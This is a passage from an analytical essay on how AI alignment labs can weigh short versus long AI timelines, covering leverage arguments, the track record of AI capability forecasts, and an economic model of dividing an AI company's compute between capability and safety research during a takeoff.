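A lab can also look for work that is useful at every date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that labs invest in safety and evaluation infrastructure that scales with capability. It also warns that many such preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

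### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of Ord's essay but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. His main reason is leverage, which is how much difference a unit of effort makes if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. He thinks leverage is higher if AI comes soon, partly because fewer people will have worked on the problem, as Cotton-Barratt argued, and partly because less will have changed by then, so people can aim their work more precisely. He also thinks early arrival is riskier and that people reason better about situations close to the present.

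He also thinks early arrival is fairly likely, giving full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. In April 2026, he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). He described his guesses there as unstable.

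Finally, Greenblatt expects work for short timelines to stay useful if AI takes longer, and thinks the reverse is less true. The example of the two agendas already has this asymmetry, since the fast agenda keeps two-thirds of its value if the milestone comes late, while the slow one keeps only an eighth if the milestone comes soon.

Leverage changes Ord's arithmetic about slow projects. Suppose the quick project pays off at any date, and that good done in a world where AI comes soon counts L times as much. The slow project is then better when

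M > 1 + L × P ÷ (1 − P)

The next table shows how many times as much good the slow project must do. It uses Ord's and Greenblatt's probabilities of arrival within five years, although Ord's milestone is more demanding.

| Leverage if AI comes soon | P = 20% (Ord) | P = 50% (Greenblatt) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 times | 1.75 | 4 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 11 |

A project ten times as good as the alternative passes in every case but the last. A project only twice as good passes comfortably on Ord's probability if leverage is equal, and barely if leverage is threefold. On Greenblatt's probability, it fails at any leverage above one. So Ord and Greenblatt can agree about Ord's best examples and still disagree about most ordinary research.

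When Wiblin read him the reply, Ord accepted most of it and said he might have focused too much on the chance that slow work arrives too late. He agreed that a theorist who plans for long timelines may be more likely to drift in an unproductive direction. But he denied that Greenblatt's reasons apply to everyone. He thought someone with a good chance of reaching a senior AI policy post by 2035 should probably carry on, and so should Bengio, who has a clear and credible plan.

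This concession matters for an alignment lab because Ord thinks Greenblatt's argument works best for the lab's theorists. A lab that wants to defend a slow agenda on Ord's grounds should be able to show that it has a project as definite as Bengio's.

Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that leverage also depends on how dangerous a lab thinks AI is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the remaining danger may come from AI arriving unusually early. The typical catastrophe might then happen at a date by which the lab gave AI only a 20% chance of arriving, and the lab should prepare for dates like that. If catastrophe is very likely, the worlds that survive may mostly be those where AI arrives late, so the lab may do more good by preparing for them. Two labs with the same timeline can therefore have good reasons to prepare for different dates.

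### What the future is worth at each date

Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is good. Forethought therefore measures the impact of work to prevent takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of a future without takeover.

Two people separately estimated that value for each of Forethought's three dates for the full automation of AI research. Each person multiplied four probabilities: that nobody seizes extreme power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values have influence, and that society then avoids serious failures of reflection or bargaining.

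| Value of the future without takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The future is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on one set of estimates and 54% more on the other, which Forethought rounds to 30–50%. Forethought puts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 at 58% to 93%. The higher figure appears to be an arithmetic slip, because Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, which makes the advantage about 75%. The main drawback of 2027 is a greater risk that a handful of people take control, while the main one for 2045 is that authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are likely to have more influence.

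A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately would achieve this larger cut, and should focus on the shorter timeline.

Funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027 because they would have so little time to start projects or train people. With more time, they might be able to hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers. Their resources could also grow. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight more years. Forethought therefore suggests that funders concentrate on timelines closer to 2035. People trying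 to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover should tentatively plan for later still, perhaps 2045.

An alignment lab is mostly a direct worker, because its trained staff can start today. But its savings and training programmes gain value over time, as a funder's money does. The lab might reasonably aim its current research at early dates and its recruitment at later ones.

The value estimates are very uncertain. Mia and Will had expected longer timelines to come out best, and they warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured short ones. Their more robust point is that a lab can't infer leverage from the risk of takeover alone.

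### Decision importance adjusted for leverage

Work on AI doesn't stop mattering on the day a milestone arrives, since people will make some of the most important decisions before it and others afterwards. In June 2026 tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, proposed that planners should replace the usual timeline with a distribution of when those decisions will happen, and then adjust it for leverage. If w is the share of decision importance in a period and m is the leverage of work aimed at it, then

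adjusted share = (w × m) ÷ (sum of w × m over all periods)

The weights come from a conversation with Greenblatt, who endorsed roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. tlevin gives work for the period before 2029 three times the leverage of work for 2029–2036, and work for the period after 2036 a third as much. Multiplying each percentage by its leverage gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, and dividing these by their total of 103.3 gives about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

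The period with the most important decisions therefore gets the smallest share. tlevin says the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong". They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The table shows how the shares shift when only the multipliers change.

| Multipliers for the four periods | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
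|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 2, 1, 1, ½ | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 3, 1, 1, ⅓ | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 5, 1, 1, ⅕ | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| ½, 1, 1, 2 | 6% | 19% | 15% | 60% |

If tlevin's multipliers measure only how much a person can reduce risk, they should also be adjusted for how good the future would be. Using Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045 would lower the share before 2029 from 44% to between 35% and 40%, a small change compared with the differences between the table's rows.

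A lab shouldn't use these shares directly as a budget, because they are the best division of effort only if returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and work aimed at one period does nothing for the others. With square-root returns, the period before 2029 should get 63% of the effort instead of 44%, and with constant returns it should get all of it.

tlevin applies the method to a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that makes someone 40% more effective until the end of 2036. A lab has a similar choice when it decides whether to give a recruit two years of training. On the unadjusted weights, someone who starts work at once covers the first three periods, worth 60 points. Someone who studies first misses the 15 points before 2029 but does 1.4 times as much with the remaining 45, for a total of 63. With a multiplier of three, the totals become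 90 and 63, and the degree is clearly the worse choice.

The decision changes when the multiplier passes 1.2. At a multiplier of three, a forecast would have to cut the weight on the years before 2029 from 15% to under 7% to make the degree worthwhile. A slightly better forecast is therefore of little use to someone who trusts the threefold figure, but someone who thinks leverage is about equal could change their mind if that weight rose from 15% to 18%.

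tlevin adds in a footnote that research for long timelines does worse than the degree. A graduate can still use the degree in many situations, but the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like years from now, and many more people will probably be working on the problem by then.

### Evidence about leverage

Leverage can also determine whether a lab should buy a forecast. Suppose the lab with the two agendas again has to choose only one. Its probability of "soon" is still one half, but it multiplies all its payoffs in the "soon" column by L.

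| Leverage if the milestone is soon | Switching point | Value of the 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 70.6% | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 50.0% | 12 |
| Equal | 44.4% | 11 |
| 2 times | 28.6% | 6 |
| 3 times | 21.1% | 1 |
| 5 times | 13.8% | 0 |

At threefold leverage, the forecast is worth almost nothing, because the lab should go fast unless it is almost 80% sure that the milestone will come late. If Greenblatt and tlevin are right about leverage, many labs should stop buying timeline forecasts and proceed with their research.

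But a lab that is unsure about leverage may want to study it. Suppose L is equally likely to be 3 or one-third. The average is 1.67, so the lab goes fast and expects 70 units. If it could learn L first, it would go slow when L was one-third and would expect 75.8 units, so learning the leverage is worth 5.8 units. A date forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth 7.7 units. At 77% accuracy the two are worth the same, and below that the lab should prefer to learn about leverage.

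This comparison overstates the value of the leverage study by assuming that the study is always right. If it were right only 80% of the time, it would be worth nothing here, because the lab would still go fast even after a report of low leverage. The case for studying leverage first is therefore strongest when date forecasts are poor and some part of leverage is easy to measure.

The productivity of safety research would be hard to measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI developer that divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Extra time is valuable only if safety research can turn it into protection, and nobody knows how well it does so. Research done later may also be more productive, which would reduce the advantage of starting early.

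Neglectedness is easier to estimate because it depends partly on what other people are doing now. A funder could ask each alignment group how many of its staff work on projects that should produce useful results within two years, within five, or later. The answers would show whether the field has already bet too heavily on an early date, as Ord suspects, though not how many people will join it by 2035.

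## Whether capability forecasts are accurate enough to pay for

A lab at even odds gains nothing from a forecaster who is right less than 55.6% of the time. If the lab could study leverage instead, the forecaster would have to be right about 77% of the time to be the better purchase. Whether anyone forecasts AI that well depends on the question. Forecasters have done fairly well on next year's benchmark scores and badly on the dates of several milestones, such as AI's first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody has a track record on the date a lab most wants to know, the arrival of transformative AI, because it hasn't arrived yet.

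### Benchmark scores a year ahead

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, invited people to forecast five benchmark scores for the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column below shows the expected gain divided by the actual gain.

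| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
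| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and missed the actual gain by about a quarter on two others. The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk would rise from medium to high, and it rose. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

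In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited forecasts of benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion for 2026, which nobody can fully grade until the year ends. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, already provides some evidence about 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly survey (LEAP) of experts, the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* puts the panel at more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters.

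*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares Todd's and other people's forecasts with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast the 2025 figure correctly several months earlier, with less information. A lab therefore needs to choose its forecasters carefully, even for a one-year forecast.

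### Dated milestones

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

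| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are closely related, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. The forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated carbon capture, so general caution about technology alone doesn't explain their errors. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so superforecasters' general skill did not protect them from error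 on AI.

The largest miss concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had done so. Forecasts usually improve as an event gets closer, but these forecasters still gave low odds a few months before the announcement.

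Older forecasts look more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) reviewed a survey, taken six years before ChatGPT, in which researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged the forecasts about right overall. Open Philanthropy (2023) graded 69 forecasts that it had commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. They showed no bias on average, but *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and publications.

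The investor-run State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its yearly predictions since 2018. Its 48% hit rate shouldn't be judged against a coin toss, because the report chooses predictions that readers will find interesting, and being right half the time about unlikely events takes a great deal of knowledge.

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. The institute's chief executive also thinks that most of them are still substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the main exception. They were only slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

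*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, makes a series of dated predictions in which an AI company automates its coding and then reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised this to 70–90%. The scenario's worst numerical error was to greatly overestimate public concern about AI, and it also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026. Its revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it predicted $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

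The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the grades depend on the method. Averaging by category in February gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. The difference matters to a planner because AI would fully automate coding in early 2028 at 60% of the scenario's pace, but in mid-2027 at 75%. Even so, few other forecasts from early 2025 have been as accurate.

### Trend lines and judgment

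Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. But anyone can extend a trend for almost nothing, so a lab should pay forecasters only for what they add to it.

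The method has a long history in AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1995 textbook that plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would overtake the best humans in 1997.

METR's time horizon is the most widely used trend today. It measures how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. When LEAP surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on 1.5-hour tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected the time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5.

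The experts' figure implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. Earlier that April, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months from METR's data, which would give a horizon of 5.5 to 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Trend lines and superforecasters can be compared more directly on when AI would match human forecasters, because both predicted the same event. Early in 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting. The extended trend predicted that AI would match superforecasters in June on questions drawn from data series and in August on questions drawn from prediction markets. AI systems did so in May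 and July, respectively. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster had expected AI to pass the human benchmark by 2028.

Forecasting from a trend line still requires choosing the right slope. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also assumed that a benchmark score that rose from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady progress at that stage means doubling to 20%.

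To date a milestone, forecasters also have to guess the line's end point. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years of work to one for the 80% horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. He also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the horizon grows steadily from Mythos's 3.1 hours, and a working year is 2,000 hours, his old settings give 2031 and his new ones give mid-2029. His actual median was mid-2028, partly because his group's model allows the doublings to speed up. The three years between 2031 and mid-2028 come from assumptions that METR's public data don't settle.

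### The arrival of transformative AI

No forecast of transformative AI has yet resolved in a way that separates good forecasters from bad ones. The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to find the people who do best on short-run questions and adopt their timelines instead. That attempt failed because the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

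Epoch AI similarly found that, among the AI Digest's respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later scored about equally well on their 2025 forecasts. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about how soon transformative AI will follow. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that transformative AI is decades away and puts less weight on benchmarks.

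The year's evidence has led some forecasters to change their forecasts substantially, but forecasters still disagree. In April and May, LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by then, the date by which the experts think it is as likely as not is closer to 2057.

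In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a large revision to his AI forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to equal the best AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics. Lifland and colleagues had revised their own forecast three days earlier, and now expect an automated researcher in 2027. Before that revision, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

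Erdil changed his forecast much less over the same year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a 20% chance that runaway progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040.

These milestones differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. But a lab with the fast and slow agendas needs to know whether the chance of an early milestone is above 44.4%. Lifland and colleagues would put it above that, and Erdil would put it well below. Both have followed the subject closely for years, but neither has a track record on this question that would settle whom to believe.

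### Vague milestones, full benchmarks and wrong inputs

Some forecasts are hard to plan with even if they turn out to be right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that there was no way to measure progress towards "high-level machine intelligence", the most common target of AI forecasts. The experts they consulted ranked "how to make forecasts action-guiding" among the field's most important problems.

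The institute's report on LEAP's 2026 timelines still has this problem, because it defines AGI in two ways. The main text defines it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote defines it as AI that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. AI could meet these definitions years apart, and a lab that needs to know when AI can do alignment research would want a third definition.

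LEAP also avoids having to judge some vague outcomes by asking panellists to forecast what the panel itself will conclude. In 2025, this led to an expected share of panellists being mistaken for a probability. The survey asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. An expected share of 30% for "rapid" does not mean a 30% chance of rapid progress, since a forecaster could be certain that about 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" whatever happened. After readers explained the error, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

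Benchmarks fail in a different way, by saturating. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 94% in under two years, leaving little room to measure further progress. Scores also become erratic near the top. Many respondents expected SWE-Bench Verified scores to approach 90% in 2025 because they had been climbing steeply, but they reached only 81%. A saturated benchmark may also leave out what matters most. RE-Bench's tasks give quick, clear feedback, and Epoch AI warns that success on them would not show that AI could do real research, where code runs to millions of lines and many tasks proceed at once.

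Forecasters also start from wrong figures. The AI Digest told its respondents that the three companies had $4.7 billion in annualised revenue, but part of that figure was months old and the true total was about $6.4 billion. The wrong starting figure explains only some of the error, because respondents who tripled the right one would still have forecast $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

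Outsiders often can't check the inputs that matter most. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing power behind its models have typically been too high. Someone who relies on those estimates will credit computing power with gains that came from better algorithms, and will then overestimate how much a chip shortage would delay AI.

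Small differences in inputs can move a forecast date by years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* contains a simple model of when AI will fully automate coding, based on how much AI speeds up programmers now. In the model, the speed-up minus one doubles at a fixed rate until the speed-up reaches 20 times, Kokotajlo's estimate for full automation.

| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Coding fully automated |
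|---|---|---|
| 4 times (survey of Anthropic's staff, April) | 3.5 months | Mid-2027 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 times (lowest figure from a METR study) | 5 months | Early 2030 |

Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its own study's estimate is too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. A lab that bought this forecast would mostly be paying for Kokotajlo's judgment of where the true figure lies between those two estimates.

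### Forecasts for a dollar or two

Until recently, a lab that wanted a good forecast on a question of its own had to hire a team of superforecasters, which Alexander says cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. AI has made such forecasts far cheaper. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, found that the most successful bots in a late-2025 tournament cost about $1.40 a question.

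AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, at least on ordinary questions about politics, business and the economy. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

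Metaculus compares bots with people on the same live questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the best bots by 20 points a question. In spring 2026, the professionals' lead across 99 questions was 1.25 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a lead of 0.26 points for the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. However, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

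Critics suspect that some systems on ForecastBench mostly copy market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human superforecasters' work, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) reached a similar conclusion from the public data. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the market price they were shown, and none reliably beat it, nor did the human superforecasters' median forecast. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from its bots, so its results are better evidence that AI can forecast independently. Alignment labs need independent forecasts because no market will price most of their questions.

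Alexander reports that forecasting methods that work well elsewhere have underestimated AI progress every year, whether people or AI systems use them. A lab would also like conditional forecasts, such as how likely its slow agenda is to succeed if it doubles the staff. When the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander consulted expected only gradual improvement.

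A low price doesn't make an inaccurate forecast useful, but at these prices a lab can ask hundreds of narrow questions and repeat them every month, which suits a staged plan.

### How often the lab's forecaster would be right

The accuracy of the AI Digest respondents' forecasts depends on the lab's threshold. Their median would have correctly predicted whether each of the four percentage scores would pass 50% by the end of 2025. At a 70% threshold, it would have been right about only two, because it put Cybench and OSWorld at about 60% and both ended above 70%. So 70% or 80% accuracy looks achievable for next year's scores if the threshold isn't too close to the likely result. That is about what the staged plan needs, since its signal must be right at least 71% of the time.

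But the lab's agenda depends on the milestone, and the benchmark is an imperfect indicator of it. Suppose a forecaster is right about a benchmark 80% of the time, and the benchmark correctly indicates whether the milestone will come soon 75% of the time. The combined forecast is then right 65% of the time and is worth 4.25 units to the lab at even odds, compared with 11 for a direct forecast of the milestone that is right 80% of the time. If the benchmark's accuracy is only 60%, the combined forecast is worth 0.2 units. Lifland and Erdil disagree about how the benchmark relates to the milestone, so better benchmark forecasts would do little to settle their dispute.

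Forecasters' habit of underestimating AI also makes their forecasts less valuable to a lab that considers "soon" and "late" equally likely. That lab will go fast unless it hears "late", so it needs to trust a "late" report. If a cautious forecaster reports "late" in 95% of the late cases but also in 76% of the soon ones, the forecast is worth nothing to this lab. A lab that starts with a 30% probability of "soon" and plans to go slow would gain 2.2 units from the same forecast, because a "soon" report from someone who seldom gives one raises that probability to 67%.

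The lab should ask such a forecaster for a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer. Superforecasters gave AI's achievements an average chance of 9.7%, which would probably have been a "no" if they had been asked for a yes-or-no answer. If they usually give 1% to things that don't happen, 10% is a warning, and a lab that knows their habits can correct for them.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone are worth buying when a measured trend leads up to that milestone, as with chess and ForecastBench. Forecasters with only judgment to go on have sometimes been wrong by decades, which is too large an error for a lab choosing between a two-year and a fifteen-year horizon.

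If the lab paid for a forecast of when transformative AI itself will arrive, it would mostly be buying one more opinion. Suppose the lab already knows that half of well-informed forecasters expect it soon and half expect it late. If the lab hires one of them at random, it is equally likely to hear either answer whatever the truth is, so it learns nothing. It would have to know which forecasters to trust, and neither the tournament nor the AI Digest survey found that it could tell this from their short-run scores.

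New measurements can change forecasts. Lifland and colleagues revised their dates because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which is still rough. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI alone could be making progress 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast. A study that narrowed this range would probably change more minds about 2027 than another survey of experts.

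## Whether other unknowns are worth more than the arrival date

A lab can spend its forecasting budget on questions other than the arrival date, such as whether its safety work also speeds up AI capabilities, what design the first dangerous AI will have, or how soon AI will be able to do alignment research itself. Each question has its own switching point, so the lab can work out what an answer is worth in the same way as it would for a forecast of the milestone.

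### Dividing compute during a takeoff

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares several unknowns of this kind, though for a different decision. Gan, an economist, models a regulator who decides how one leading AI company should divide its computing power among capability research (which builds stronger models), safety research (which makes them less dangerous), and serving customers. At "full speed", the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%.

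The takeoff lasts 18 months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Computing power doubles every six months, and at full speed there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The regulator can move compute into safety research as long as customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and no stage of AI progress arrives more than 12 months late.

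Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

monthly risk = (a + b × v) × e^(−S)

Here a is the danger of running AI at its current level for a month, b is the danger of each further advance, and v is the speed of advance. If safety research gets a share s of the compute, S grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)]

The first half is what the company learns without dedicated compute, for instance by studying models that customers already use. The monthly risks sum to H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

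If customers give up as much compute as the limits allow, at a steady rate, safety research gets 14.8% of the compute instead of 5%. Knowledge then grows 36% faster, the monthly risk at the end of the takeoff is 43% lower, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

The regulator could instead take the compute from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays the end of capability research, when customers can have its compute. Gan finds that the regulator should take the compute from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff, and from capability research if customers could use less. The length of the takeoff hardly affects this threshold, which is 60.6% for a nine-month takeoff and 60.9% for a 36-month one. In Gan's two main cases, customers could use 45% or 95%, both far from the threshold.

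A forecast of the takeoff's length would therefore be worth almost nothing to a regulator deciding who should pay, even though the length greatly affects safety. With the best schedule Gan found for taking compute from customers, the probability of catastrophe is 51% if the takeoff lasts 18 months and 25% if it lasts 36.

The company's accounts would be more useful than the arrival date. If capability research uses more than 64% of compute, it should be worthwhile no matter what customers could use later. According to Anthropic's filings, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be above or below 64%.

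### What the regulator would gain by knowing more

Gan then supposes that the regulator must fix the three shares before learning how well safety research works. The 13 possible safety technologies differ in how productive safety research is, whether its lessons still apply to stronger models, whether it benefits from growing compute, whether danger continues after the takeoff, and whether safety research spills over into capabilities. When it does, a unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does.

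For each technology, Gan finds the lowest risk the regulator could have reached by knowing the technology in advance. The regret of a choice is how far its risk exceeds that minimum. The minimax-regret rule selects the shares whose largest regret is smallest, so the regulator doesn't need to assign probabilities to the technologies. If customers could use all the freed compute, the rule leaves capability research at 50% and sets safety research at 14.5%.

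| Safety technology | Risk of catastrophe | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 96.8% | 0 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 30.7% | 0 |
| Lessons transfer only partly to stronger models | 77.1% | 0 |
| Spillover | 58.7% | 5.44 |
| Spillover, and safety work benefits from growing compute | 36.2% | 5.90 |

The regulator would choose the same shares even after hearing alarming news about productivity. In the ten technologies without spillover, committing to shares before learning productivity raises risk by at most 0.28 percentage points, at every budget in this exercise and whether or not customers could use the freed compute.

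Spillover is different because it changes which shares the regulator can choose. When safety research also improves the company's models, customers lose less, so the regulator could choose more safety research within the same limit. A regulator who doesn't know about the spillover has to choose shares that would stay within the limit without it, so safety research gets less than it could. Gan calculates that if the regulator could find out in advance whether there is spillover, the largest regret would fall from 5.90 points to zero. Finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

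Regret is what the regulator would have gained by knowing the technology, so perfect information is worth at most the average regret, weighted by each technology's probability. A regulator who assigned a 10% probability to the worst spillover case and 90% to technologies without spillover would gain at most about 0.6 points from perfect information.

The danger levels are assumptions, and Gan calls the results conditional on them. The regulator can choose only constant shares from a grid, and gets the information free and without error. Without spillover, a nine-month takeoff raises the largest regret to 1.13 points, so takeoff speed has some effect on what is worth knowing. Gan also does not estimate the value of forecasting an arrival date, because the model starts when AI can already automate coding.

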